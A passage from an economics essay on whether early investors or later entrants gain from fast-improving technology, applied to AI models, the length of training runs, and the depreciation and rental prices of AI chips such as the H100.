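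The reply also fails if clearing the old plant is expensive, or if managers and workers resist a technology that makes their skills less valuable. In such cases, the incumbent would be better off without its old plant or organisation.

### What happened to incumbents and pioneers

In *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (2001), Bart Hobijn and Boyan Jovanovic looked for this handicap in share prices. The total value of American listed companies fell from slightly more than GDP in 1972 to less than half of GDP by 1974. It stayed low for about a decade and then rose to around twice GDP by the end of the 1990s.

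Hobijn and Jovanovic argued that investors realised in the early 1970s that computers would transform business and that many existing companies would adapt badly. The incumbents lost value immediately, while many of the eventual winners had not yet been founded or listed. Hobijn and Jovanovic grouped companies by when they joined the stock market and found that newer ones accounted for much of the later recovery. The industries that later invested most heavily in information technology had also lost the most value in 1973 and 1974. Energy-intensive industries did not lose the most, which counts against the rival explanation that the 1973 oil crisis caused the fall.

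The industry comparison is the strongest part of this evidence, because many other things went wrong for the American economy in those years. But a better technology makes existing machines less valuable even if their owner adopts it at once, so a fall in value does not prove that incumbents were unable to rebuild.

Evidence on individual products also favors later entrants, though less than it first appears. *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) found that almost half of pioneers failed. Golder and Tellis relied on reports published at the time, because surveys of existing companies let successful survivors describe themselves as pioneers. Such surveys had put pioneers' average market share at about 30%. Golder and Tellis found that it was about 10%, and that pioneers still led in only 11% of product categories.

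The study's early leaders entered their markets an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8% failed, and their average market share was 28%. But a company counted as an early leader only if it had already overtaken its competitors, so the 8% failure rate does not apply to a typical firm that waits. The study supports the claim that being first gives little protection more strongly than the claim that coming later is safe.

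### Knowledge that comes from doing the work

An early investor may learn things that others cannot easily copy. In another 1962 paper, *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, Arrow built a theory of growth on this idea. One of his examples was aircraft manufacturing, where the labour needed per airframe fell by about a fifth each time the total built doubled.

Suppose a firm's cost per machine falls 20% each time the total number it has made doubles, and a leader has made 8,000 machines while a follower has made 1,000. The leader is three doublings ahead, so its cost per machine is 0.8³, or about 51%, of the follower's. The follower would have difficulty entering the market.

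The gap is much smaller if the follower learns from the leader's experience. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) found that the cost of memory chips also fell by about 20% with each doubling of experience. A company learned about a third as much from a chip made by a rival as from one of its own. At that rate, the leader in the example has experience equivalent to about 8,300 machines and the follower about 3,700, so the leader's cost is only 23% lower.

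Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of memory chips helped little with the next. In such an industry, each new generation gives later entrants another chance to compete. Learning by doing protects an early investor best when technology changes slowly or when experience carries over to the next generation.

### How long an AI lead lasts

The results AI developers achieve quickly become cheaper to reproduce. Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimate of a five- to tenfold yearly fall in price appeared earlier, found that prices fell fastest for the best results. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of achieving a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. At the faster rate, a result that cost $1,000 would cost about $32 a year later.

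Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token fell even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues instead measured the price of completing the whole test, which is better for this purpose because recent models often use many more tokens to reach an answer.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. The leader therefore pays more each year for the newest capability, even as the cost to followers of using what was new a year ago keeps falling.

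Training costs have fallen in a similar way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer who waits a year needs 37% as much computing to match today's model, and each unit of computing will probably cost less too. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

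Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a more direct measure of how soon others catch up. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or eight points on the index.

The lag is longer on some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of visual and spatial reasoning. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag, because developers who are behind can train their models with those tests in mind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

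Followers may also catch up with much less computing. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing as training GPT-5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Some savings of this kind may come from distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a leading model's answers.

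These lags measure how long a leader has before others can offer something similar. They do not show that followers make money. A company that releases a model for anyone to download gives away much of what it could have charged for, so most of the benefit may go to users.

### A frontier model as short-lived capital

An AI model does not wear out, but its owner may have only a few months to earn back what it cost. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated whether OpenAI managed this with GPT-5. OpenAI does not publish accounts for individual models, so they counted the revenue and costs of all its products from GPT-5's release in August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it in December.

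| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue over four months | $6 billion |
| Computing needed to serve users | $4 billion |
| Gross profit (revenue minus that computing) | $2 billion |
| Staff, marketing and administration, excluding research | $1.7 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before release | $5 billion |

After other running costs, OpenAI had almost nothing left to pay for research. Even its gross profit covered only two-fifths of the $5 billion research bill. At $500 million a month, gross profit would have taken ten months to cover the bill, or about eight if it had grown as fast as the company's revenue, which was tripling every year. GPT-5 had four months, and according to Sevilla and colleagues, a Google model had arguably overtaken it within three.

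The result depends on how much of the research spending is attributed to GPT-5. Some of the $5 billion presumably paid for research that OpenAI also used in later models. If at least 60% of the spending was an investment in those successors, GPT-5's gross profit covered the rest. But the estimate leaves out research done before April 2025, some of which must have contributed to GPT-5. An unprofitable model can also be worth building if it attracts customers who stay for the next one.

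The developer's lasting asset may therefore be its knowledge and customers, with each model only a short-lived product. An investor who bought only the finished model would have lost out, but the developer may still have made a good investment, provided its knowledge stays ahead of what competitors learn from the same release.

### What standing still costs an AI developer

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models AI systems as assets whose value depends on how they compare with competitors' systems. If the frontier advances by 10% a year, a system that stops improving loses nearly 30% of its value each year, even though it works as well as before.

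The loss is larger than 10% because customers leave. In the model, a developer's market share depends on its capability raised to a power θ, relative to its competitors. With N developers of equal size, the value of a model that stands still falls at the rate

g · (1 + θ·(1 − 1/N))

where g here is the growth of capability at the frontier. Zhang and Zhang set θ at 2.5 and N at 4, so the bracket is about 2.9. Of the 29% yearly loss, 10 points come from falling behind the frontier and about 19 from losing customers. If customers cared less about quality and θ were 1, the loss would be 17.5%.

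Zhang and Zhang got the 30% by choosing plausible values for their model's parameters, not by measuring it in the market. The paper is also inconsistent about the figure. Its simulation gives a starting depreciation rate of about 23%, including 8% for physical wear, but the stated parameters imply about 37%. The useful part is the mechanism, which implies that a developer's loss can be larger than the improvement that caused it.

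The same mechanism can favor a leader that keeps investing. In one simulation, Zhang and Zhang gave one of four equal developers a permanent research advantage, equivalent to investing 50% more. That developer took almost the whole market within five years. Its better models attracted more users, whose data improved the models further, and competitors' assets became nearly worthless. Rapid obsolescence hurts any developer that stops investing, but it does not necessarily help later entrants, because a developer that has fallen behind may earn too little to catch up.

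No AI developer had a large lead by September 2026. OpenAI's best model then scored 166 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and Anthropic's scored 164. If eight points correspond to about four months of progress, the two companies were about a month apart. Anthropic was ahead on software engineering tests.

### When a lead reinforces itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report by Sytsma (2026) for the research organisation RAND, examines when an early lead in AI would keep growing. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. The leader's technology helps it use AI more widely, it learns from wider use how to improve the technology, and it spends the extra income on more hardware. Imitation and the follower's own investment reduce the lead.

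Suppose that, left alone, a lead in technology and a lead in the use of AI would each shrink at 20% a year. Suppose also that each lead adds to the other every year by a fraction of its own size. If that fraction is 10%, two equal leads shrink at 10% a year and halve in about seven years. If it is 30%, they grow at 10% a year and double in about seven. In general, when hardware is plentiful, a lead grows without any AI system improving itself if

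β·ρ > λ_x·λ_z

where β is how strongly use improves technology, ρ is how strongly technology increases use, and λ_x and λ_z are the rates at which the two leads would change if left alone, both negative here. In the second case, 0.3 × 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.2.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The leads faded in about 20% of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of those, 96% involved what Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research, so a lead in technology keeps growing.

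These shares reflect the chosen ranges more than the likely future. Sytsma drew the growth rate of a technology lead evenly from −30% to +50% a year, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Roughly 78% of those ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The 50% upper limit is based on the assumption that the leader would keep a quarter of its speed-up in software progress despite imitation. If followers could copy everything immediately, the lead would not grow this way.

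Sytsma widened the model's range for capital depreciation from 7–12% a year to 1–25% and found no material change in how often a lasting advantage arose. This is a weak test of the follower's advantage, because faster depreciation shortens the life of both sides' capital but does not let the follower buy better machines than the leader bought earlier. Hardware leads in the model do shrink by about 10% to 37% a year if nothing sustains them, but Sytsma based those rates on how long factories and data centres take to build, not on how fast chips improve.

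The lag of open-weight models grew from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. This fits neither immediate copying by followers, which would keep the lag close to zero, nor strongly self-reinforcing leads, which should make it grow fast. But this lag is between companies, while Sytsma's model compares whole economies, and less than a year is too short to rule out slow divergence.

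### When the investors lose and the capital remains

Early investors can lose money and still change the economy for those who come later. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an investment boom in which investors expect too much from AI. High share prices encourage firms to build, and the extra capital may remain after prices fall.

In the model, AI does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. As they get richer, they save a larger share of their income and accept a lower return. An economy that already has a lot of AI capital can therefore sustain it, while one with little may remain at that low level. If investors judged returns correctly from the beginning, the low-capital economy would never cross the threshold between the low and high levels.

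Excessive optimism can carry it across, provided that it lasts long enough. Investors learn from disappointing returns, and their belief in an extra return fades according to

x(t) = x(0)/(1 + h·t)

where h is how quickly they start to learn. If they begin by expecting an extra 6% a year and h is 0.5, they still expect 3% after two years and 2% after four. The optimism needed to keep the boom going also falls once firms have started to deploy AI, and it reaches zero at the threshold. If the economy gets there in time, the capital stock stays high after prices correct. The original machines still wear out, but their owners find it worthwhile to replace them. If investors lose faith too soon, share prices crash and the capital stock gradually shrinks to its old level.

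In this model, workers' wages never fall below their starting level, even if the boom fails, and end up higher if it succeeds. The capital owners who finance the boom consume less while it lasts, earn less than they expected and bear the fall in asset prices. Caballero treats them as a single group, so the same owners hold the capital before and after the correction. In practice, some would go bankrupt, and later entrants could buy their assets cheaply, as Iridium's buyers did.

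The model illustrates what could happen, without estimating how likely it is. The permanent effect of a boom depends on the assumption that capital owners save more as they get richer. Without that assumption, the model generally has only one long-run level of capital, and the economy returns to it after any boom.

### If everyone waits

Later entrants can benefit from progress that other developers paid for, but if every developer waits for others to invest, the technology stops advancing. This is a free-rider problem, in which each firm would rather let another pay for something that benefits them all.

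Suppose developing the next generation of AI would cost $5 billion, and every developer would gain $8 billion once it existed, because they could all copy it at once for nothing. If the developers decide independently and at the same time, each can pay up and gain $3 billion for certain, or hold back and gain $8 billion if someone else pays. When all of them choose with the same probability, the two options are equally attractive only if the chance that nobody else pays is 5/8. With N developers, the chance that nobody pays at all is then

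(5/8)^(N/(N − 1))

The chance that nobody invests is 39% with two developers and 56% with five. Adding potential investors makes it less likely that anyone invests, even though the total benefit is larger. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 and named it the volunteer's dilemma.

A longer head start helps a developer recover more of its research spending. GPT-5's gross profit was about $500 million a month, so at that rate a ten-month lead would have paid for $5 billion of research. A three-month lead would have paid for only $1.5 billion. The developer would have needed another reason to spend the remaining $3.5 billion, such as gaining knowledge it could use in later models. Investors as optimistic as those in Caballero's model might also cover the difference, in which case their losses would pay for progress that others use.

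Waiting to buy machines partly corrects itself. If nobody buys and chipmakers stop improving their chips, g falls towards zero, and the yield needed to justify a purchase falls from r + d + g towards r + d. Some buyers then have reason to return, and their money can pay for new chip research. Waiting for others to do the research does not correct itself in this way, because a pause does not raise what a discoverer can earn if competitors can copy the discovery immediately.

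## Do AI developers face the trade-off? The evidence from training runs

The astronomers of 1999 had to choose between starting a computation at once and waiting for a faster computer. AI developers seem to face the same choice when they plan a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. During a run, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its answers) until it predicts its training data well. The model's capability depends largely on the total computing in the run, which is the chips' combined speed multiplied by the run's length. A developer who wants more computing by a given date can start early and run for longer, or start later on better chips.

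### Why a long run can lose to a later one

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI argued that this choice limits how long a run can sensibly last. They imagined a developer with a fixed budget who spends all of it on chips the day the run starts and must finish by a deadline. This is the fixed-deadline version of the wait calculation, so the best length is again one e-folding time, 1/g, however far away the deadline is.

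Developers are often willing to let a deadline slip, but competition can have the same effect as a fixed deadline. Suppose three developers spend the same amount and release their models on the same day. Better chips and training methods together make each dollar 2.3 times as productive every year. The first developer's run took three years, the second's 1.2 years and the third's three months. If a better method counts as additional computing, the second run used 76% more computing than the first and 2.2 times as much as the third. Sevilla and colleagues therefore expect the model trained with the most computing in any quarter to come from the developer whose run was closest to 1/g, about 1.2 years in this example, even if no developer calculated it.

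### What improves while a developer waits

The best length for a training run depends on which kinds of progress the developer would miss by starting early. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that hardware performance per dollar was doubling every 2.46 years (g = 0.281). If hardware is the only thing improving, no run should last longer than 3.6 years.

Software was improving faster. In image recognition, the computing needed to reach a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.541 a year. Adding the two rates gives 0.822 and a best run length of 1.2 years. Better software is disembodied progress for the owner of a chip, but much of it is effectively embodied for a run that has already started, because the developer chooses the training recipe at the beginning and may not be able to change it halfway. A long run can therefore become obsolete even if its chips do not.

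Developers' spending on their largest runs was also growing about 2.8-fold a year, so a developer who waited could expect to have more money. That adds 1.03 to the rate and cuts the best run length to 6.5 months. Epoch AI originally gave 2.5 months for this case and corrected the error in 2023.

| What grows or improves | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makes no difference | 3.6 years |
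| Chips and software | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips and budget | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips, software and budget | No | 6.5 months |
| Chips, software and budget | Yes | 10.2 months |

### Adding chips during a run

A developer who can add chips to a run does not need to wait for a larger budget. Suppose a developer has $100 million today, will receive another $100 million in a year, and must finish in two years. In a year, a dollar will buy 32% more computing. One unit is the work that $1 million of today's chips can do in a year.

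If the developer has to buy all the chips before starting, a run that starts today does 200 units of work and one that starts in a year does 265, so waiting is better. But if the developer can add chips during the run, it can start today and spend the second $100 million when it arrives. The first chips do 200 units and the second batch does 132, for a total of 332. The later money buys the same chips on the same date whether or not the run has started, so the developer only has to decide when to spend the money it already has. This is the fixed-budget problem, so the best length is again 3.6 years.

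In May 2026, Epoch AI added a case in which developers can add chips during a run but cannot change the training recipe. The best length for such a run is 10.2 months. About 40% of the computing comes from chips added after the start, which must use the original recipe even though a later start would give them a better one. Faster budget growth means more of the computing uses the old recipe, so the best length is shorter than the 1.2 years for a fixed budget. It is longer than 6.5 months because the developer can spend new money during the run instead of delaying the start to wait for it.

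Adding chips is harder than the calculation makes it look. Training usually keeps all the chips in step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that divides the chips into groups, each working at its own pace and exchanging results in the background. A group can drop out and rejoin later. Two generations of Google's chips, running at different speeds, can also share a run without making the model worse, so a developer can add new chips and keep using the old ones.

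The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), simulates a run on 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. Divided into 16 groups, the chips spend 86% of their time on useful work, compared with 40% in a single group that shrinks and regrows as chips fail and recover. In a real test, Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions. That is small for a frontier model, so the method has not yet been shown to work as well at full scale.

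### Newer estimates of the limit

Epoch AI later updated its estimate for the case in which chips and software improve. It put software progress at a factor of 3 a year and hardware progress at a factor of 1.35, which gives a best training run length of 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It left out growing budgets, reasoning that developers could, with some engineering, add new chips during a run.

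Actual runs were shorter than this, but among language models that ranked in the top five for training compute at release, they had lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029. Longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so reaching the limit could slow that growth unless developers made up for it with more chips.

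The forecast date depends a good deal on where the trend line starts. The model with the most training compute in Epoch AI's list of run lengths is Grok 3, released in February 2025 after a 90-day run. If run lengths grew by a factor of 1.4 a year from there, they would not reach 8.6 months until spring 2028. Across notable models of all kinds, run lengths have grown by a factor of only 1.2 a year since 2010.

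The limit itself has probably fallen since the update. The newer figure for chips from Epoch AI, 49% a year, brings it down to eight months with software still improving threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, puts software progress much higher, at about 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. The best length then depends mainly on software:

| Software progress per year | Best length if chips improve by 49% a year |
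|---|---|
| 2 times | 11 months |
| 3 times | 8 months |
| 10 times | 4.4 months |
| 50 times | 2.8 months |

Growing budgets shorten the limit further. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, and with software improving threefold a year, the formula for the 10.2-month case gives a limit of about six months instead of eight.

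However, a tenfold rate may overstate what a developer gains by waiting. According to the February essay, much of the measured progress probably comes from better data, which may be easier to introduce during a run than a new design. Some comes from methods that help more in larger runs. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in a tiny run and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. A developer who waits but doesn't increase the size of the run misses that extra gain.

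A better recipe can greatly reduce the computing a training run needs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computing. Judged by how well each model predicts text it has not seen, Magic needed 45 times less computing on research papers and 127 times less on mathematics. If a developer partway through a long run with DeepSeek's recipe had known Magic's, it would have done better to stop and start again with that one.

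### A test against 95 past runs

In 2023, students mentored by Epoch AI checked the 2022 calculation against what developers had done. They began with 746 training runs, but most had no recorded length, and only 95 had enough information for most of the tests.

The longest run took 4,320 hours, or six months. With the estimates of software progress available in 2023, the upper limits in the different cases ranged from 5.4 to 42.6 months, so this run exceeded only the shortest limit.

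The calculation was much worse at describing how developers behave. If they were trading run length against better chips, they should have used recent chips. But the chips in an average run were 2.54 years out of date and delivered about half as much performance per dollar as the best available. Within any given year, longer runs should also have used worse chips, because they had started earlier. The researchers found no such relationship in any year except 2016, for which they had only four runs. The results were similar when they looked only at longer or larger runs.

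Chips improve in jumps, with a new generation every year or two. Most training runs end before the next one is released, so a developer who waits a few more weeks usually gets the same chips. The longest runs also delivered the most computing per dollar, which suggests that developers could have got more for their money by training for longer.

A laboratory that trains on three-year-old chips has not necessarily misjudged when to buy. The researchers generally charged each run the full list price of its chips, but that price is a sunk cost for a laboratory that already owns them.

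The researchers also asked developers directly. Many did not answer or could not discuss the subject. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, replied that progress was too hard to predict for anyone to plan around it. They also claimed that OpenAI had changed the hardware for GPT-4 partway through training, which lengthened the run.

The researchers were more than 95% confident that the calculation did not describe past decisions, and 85% confident that it would not describe future ones. They still thought most of its upper limits were plausible, but noted that many other theories would fit the same data. They made their own rough estimate by extending the trend in each year's longest run, which put the longest run in 2030 at about 6.6 months.

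Jaime Sevilla, the lead author of the 2022 calculation, replied that it still gave a convincing upper limit. Sevilla said developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. Sevilla still expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold, as long as chips and software kept improving as fast as they had.

OpenAI's GPT-5 seems to fit this account. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, new methods for the last stage of training let GPT-5 outperform GPT-4.5 with less computing. That result matches the calculation, but OpenAI probably chose the smaller scale because of competition, since applying the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken longer.

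### A ten-month run and its two-month successor

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run of OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. The run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019 and included 180 days of training, the same length as the longest run in the 2023 test. Including restarts and discarded work, it took almost ten months, which would also have exceeded the 9.1-month limit for growing budgets.

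About every two weeks, OpenAI's engineers changed the model, the training method or the version of the game, and carried over what the system had already learned. They called this "surgery" and did it more than 20 times. Starting again after each change would have taken an estimated 40 months. The system beat the world champions in April 2019.

OpenAI then trained a second system from scratch, using the final recipe throughout. This took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for the first system, and the second won more than 98% of its games against the first. The first system was weaker even though surgery had let OpenAI add improvements during its long run.

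OpenAI could not have skipped the first system and waited to build the second, because many of the improvements in the second system's recipe were lessons from the ten-month run. The wait calculation assumes that progress will happen during the wait, but here the early run produced it. A competitor who waited could have saved four-fifths of the computing only if it had also learned those lessons, from OpenAI's publications or its former employees.

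### When chips have other uses

The 2022 calculation counts the whole price of the chips as a cost of one run, even though their owner can then use them for the next run, rent them out or sell them. The run's actual cost is only the value the chips lose during it, plus the interest on their price. With this correction, buying chips shortly before the deadline is no longer wasteful, and the best run is shorter than 1/g.

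The extra months of a long run add relatively little. At Epoch AI's updated rates, and counting better software as additional computing, a three-month run gets about two-thirds as much out of its budget as an 8.6-month run that ends on the same day, but it needs its chips for only about a third as long. If the developer has other useful work for the chips in the remaining time, the shorter run is probably better.

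This effect is stronger when developers rent chips. At constant rents, 100,000 chips for 30 days cost the same as 10,000 chips for 300 days. The shorter run can start nine months later and use a better recipe. If rents fall in the meantime, the shorter run is also cheaper. A developer who could rent any number of chips for any length of time should therefore wait until just before the deadline and train almost instantly.

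Two things prevent that. First, training does not speed up in proportion to the number of chips. When Berner and colleagues compared an early stage of training at different scales, using eight times as many machines made training only about 2.5 times as fast, so the faster run used about three times as much computing. Second, no one has enough spare chips for the largest runs. Sevilla and colleagues expected their calculation to fail for renters who need only a small part of the available capacity, but thought it more useful for the largest runs, which need a large share of it.

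Developers also have other uses for their chips before a training run begins. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments, rather than for training runs for finished models or for answering users. Some of this work helps a developer decide when to start a run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that developers want to be sure of their algorithms before they pay for a long run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

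Suppose a developer already owns its chips, wants the best possible model in two years, and expects training software to become three times as efficient each year. A two-year run that starts today gets 2 years of computing at today's efficiency. A run that starts after 13 months and lasts 11 gets the equivalent of 3 years, because its software is more than three times as efficient. The developer should postpone the run, but it can use the chips during those 13 months to run experiments, serve customers or train a smaller model. The wait calculation therefore limits how long a developer should commit to a single run, but it is not a reason to leave chips idle or stop buying more.

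Developers are still paying for computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold.

A developer's decision whether to buy chips now or wait depends on the threshold r + d + g, where g counts only the improvement in chips. Software improvements that work equally well on old and new chips shorten the best training run but do not raise the threshold. In late 2025, chip racks seemed to yield about twice the threshold in rent, so a developer could have been right to postpone a training run and order more chips on the same day.

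## How fast AI chips lose their value

AI chips have not lost value at the steady rate used in the threshold r + d + g. Contract rents for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, fell for two years and then rose by more than a third in five months, even though much better chips were already on sale.

### Personal computers lost value without wearing out

The best evidence on how much of the loss comes from wear and how much from technological progress is from older machines. Geske and colleagues found that wear hardly mattered for the used personal computers they studied. The falling price of new machines caused most of the computers' loss of value, and incompatibility with current software and networks caused the next largest part.

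The paper's example of incompatibility is the IBM AT, a 1980s computer. The AT could have produced the paper almost as well as a new laptop, but it could not run current programs, and its old software did not work with new printers.

Doms, Dunn and colleagues found in *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?* that computers lost about half of their remaining value with each year of use. The rate for all computers may be even higher if the price data exclude machines that people threw away, a gap that Geske and colleagues acknowledge in their own data.

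AI chips might wear out faster than personal computers because they run under heavy load day and night. But new software has often made old AI chips more useful, whereas it made old personal computers less useful.

### The dispute over six-year lives

A company that buys a chip spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use it, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that the large technology companies assume about six years, while their critics say three. For every $100 billion of chips, a six-year life means a charge of $16.7 billion a year, and a three-year life means $33.3 billion. The total charge is the same, but assuming a longer life makes reported profits higher in the early years.

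Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, thinks the companies assume their chips will last too long. According to Rajgopal's *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), Burry estimates that the largest of them will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

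Other companies point to old chips that are still in use. According to Zeoli, Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were running at full capacity, and Nvidia's finance chief has said much the same of the A100, which dates from 2020. Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight years and Google's retired the P100 after nine, both for reasons other than chip failure. All these companies benefit if investors believe that chips last, but the opposing claim, that heavily used chips last one to three years, comes from a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet engineer.

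Even if chips last six years, charging the same depreciation every year can overstate current profits. By Zeoli's estimate, an H100 bought for $40,000 in 2023 earned $32,500 in its first year and will earn about $12,000 in its sixth. Depreciation is $6,667 in both years, or 21% of the chip's earnings in the first and 56% in the sixth. This would average out in a fleet with chips of every age, but companies have been buying so fast that most of their chips are new. Depreciation is 31% of earnings in a fleet growing by 50% a year and 40% in one that has stopped growing, so an end to growth would by itself reduce reported margins by about nine percentage points. This partly supports Burry's suspicion of current profits, but not a three-year life for the chips.

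### What a chip is worth

None of this shows whether the chips were a good investment because, as Rajgopal points out, a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still earn too little on it. Rajgopal also notes that people in the dispute mean different things by a chip's value. The table values the $40,000 H100 after two years using four of these meanings.

| Measure | Meaning | H100 after two years |
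|---|---|---|
| Book value | Price paid, minus depreciation so far | $26,700 |
| Replacement cost | Price today of the same capability, bought new | $18,000 |
| Value in use | Present value of what the chip will still earn for its owner | $46,000 |
| Resale value | What a buyer would pay for it today | Varies with the market |

The replacement cost is based on chips improving at their average rate since 2023, a g of 0.40. The value in use is based on 5% interest and uses Zeoli's figures for the remaining four years, $14,700 in the first and about $12,000 in each of the other three. If everyone could buy an H100's capability for $18,000, nobody would pay rents worth $46,000 for it. A gap that large requires a shortage of new chips, and in late 2025 few owners foresaw how severe it would become.

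Book value can stay well above resale value for years. Under American accounting rules, a company writes equipment down only if the cash it expects the equipment to bring in, without any discount for interest, is less than the book value. An owner who expects the H100 to bring in another $28,000 can leave it in the accounts at $26,700, even if no buyer would pay more than $15,000.

Replacement cost and resale value matter most to an investor deciding when to buy, because they show how an early buyer fares against a later entrant. But Rajgopal describes the market for used AI chips as thin, with prices that swing with shortages and gluts. In October 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200s were reselling at 158% of their original price, according to Silicon Data figures in HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026). But Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips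 can finance the AI boom* (2026) reported the same month that banks and investors thought the chips were worth less than Nvidia did.

### How often the chips fail

The most often quoted failure rate for H100s, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 of them. In 54 days, faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times and faulty chip memory 72 times, or about nine interruptions a year per hundred chips. But as Zeoli points out, Meta was counting interruptions, and most memory errors need only a restart.

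In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Bode and Bauer (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, an AI cluster at the University of Illinois. The average time between errors was over 30 times longer for memory than for the rest of the chip's hardware. The least reliable part was a small processor that Nvidia had recently added to manage the chip. Errors in the links between chips did not always stop a job, because the links can detect a fault and send the data again.

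Few of Delta's chips needed replacing. Zeoli counts six replacements among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The reported yearly rates, 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s, imply that four were A100s and two were H100s. With only two H100 failures, the true rate for H100s could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year, and 146 days is too short to show what happens as they age. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s at over 80% of capacity for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct.

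A d of about 1% a year therefore seems reasonable for AI chips. Even if every stoppage at Meta had destroyed a chip, d would have been 9% a year, far below the 40% a year lost to better technology. As with personal computers, incompatibility may end a chip's life before wear does. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation from CUDA, its main programming software, eight years after those chips launched.

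### What an H100 has rented for

Rents measure how fast a chip's earning power declines, but the same chip rents at several prices at once. Customers can rent by the hour without commitment, or sign a contract for a year or more at a lower rate. Advertised prices can also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in deals with smaller cloud companies, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

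Zeoli reports that H100s rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and that one-year contracts fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025. Much of that difference of almost 80% is the discount for committing to a year, so comparing the two figures overstates how far rental prices fell. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* tracks the two kinds of price separately. Its composite index combines prices from across the cloud market with surveys of contracts, and gives most weight to the largest cloud companies.

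| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contracts, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| January–March 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

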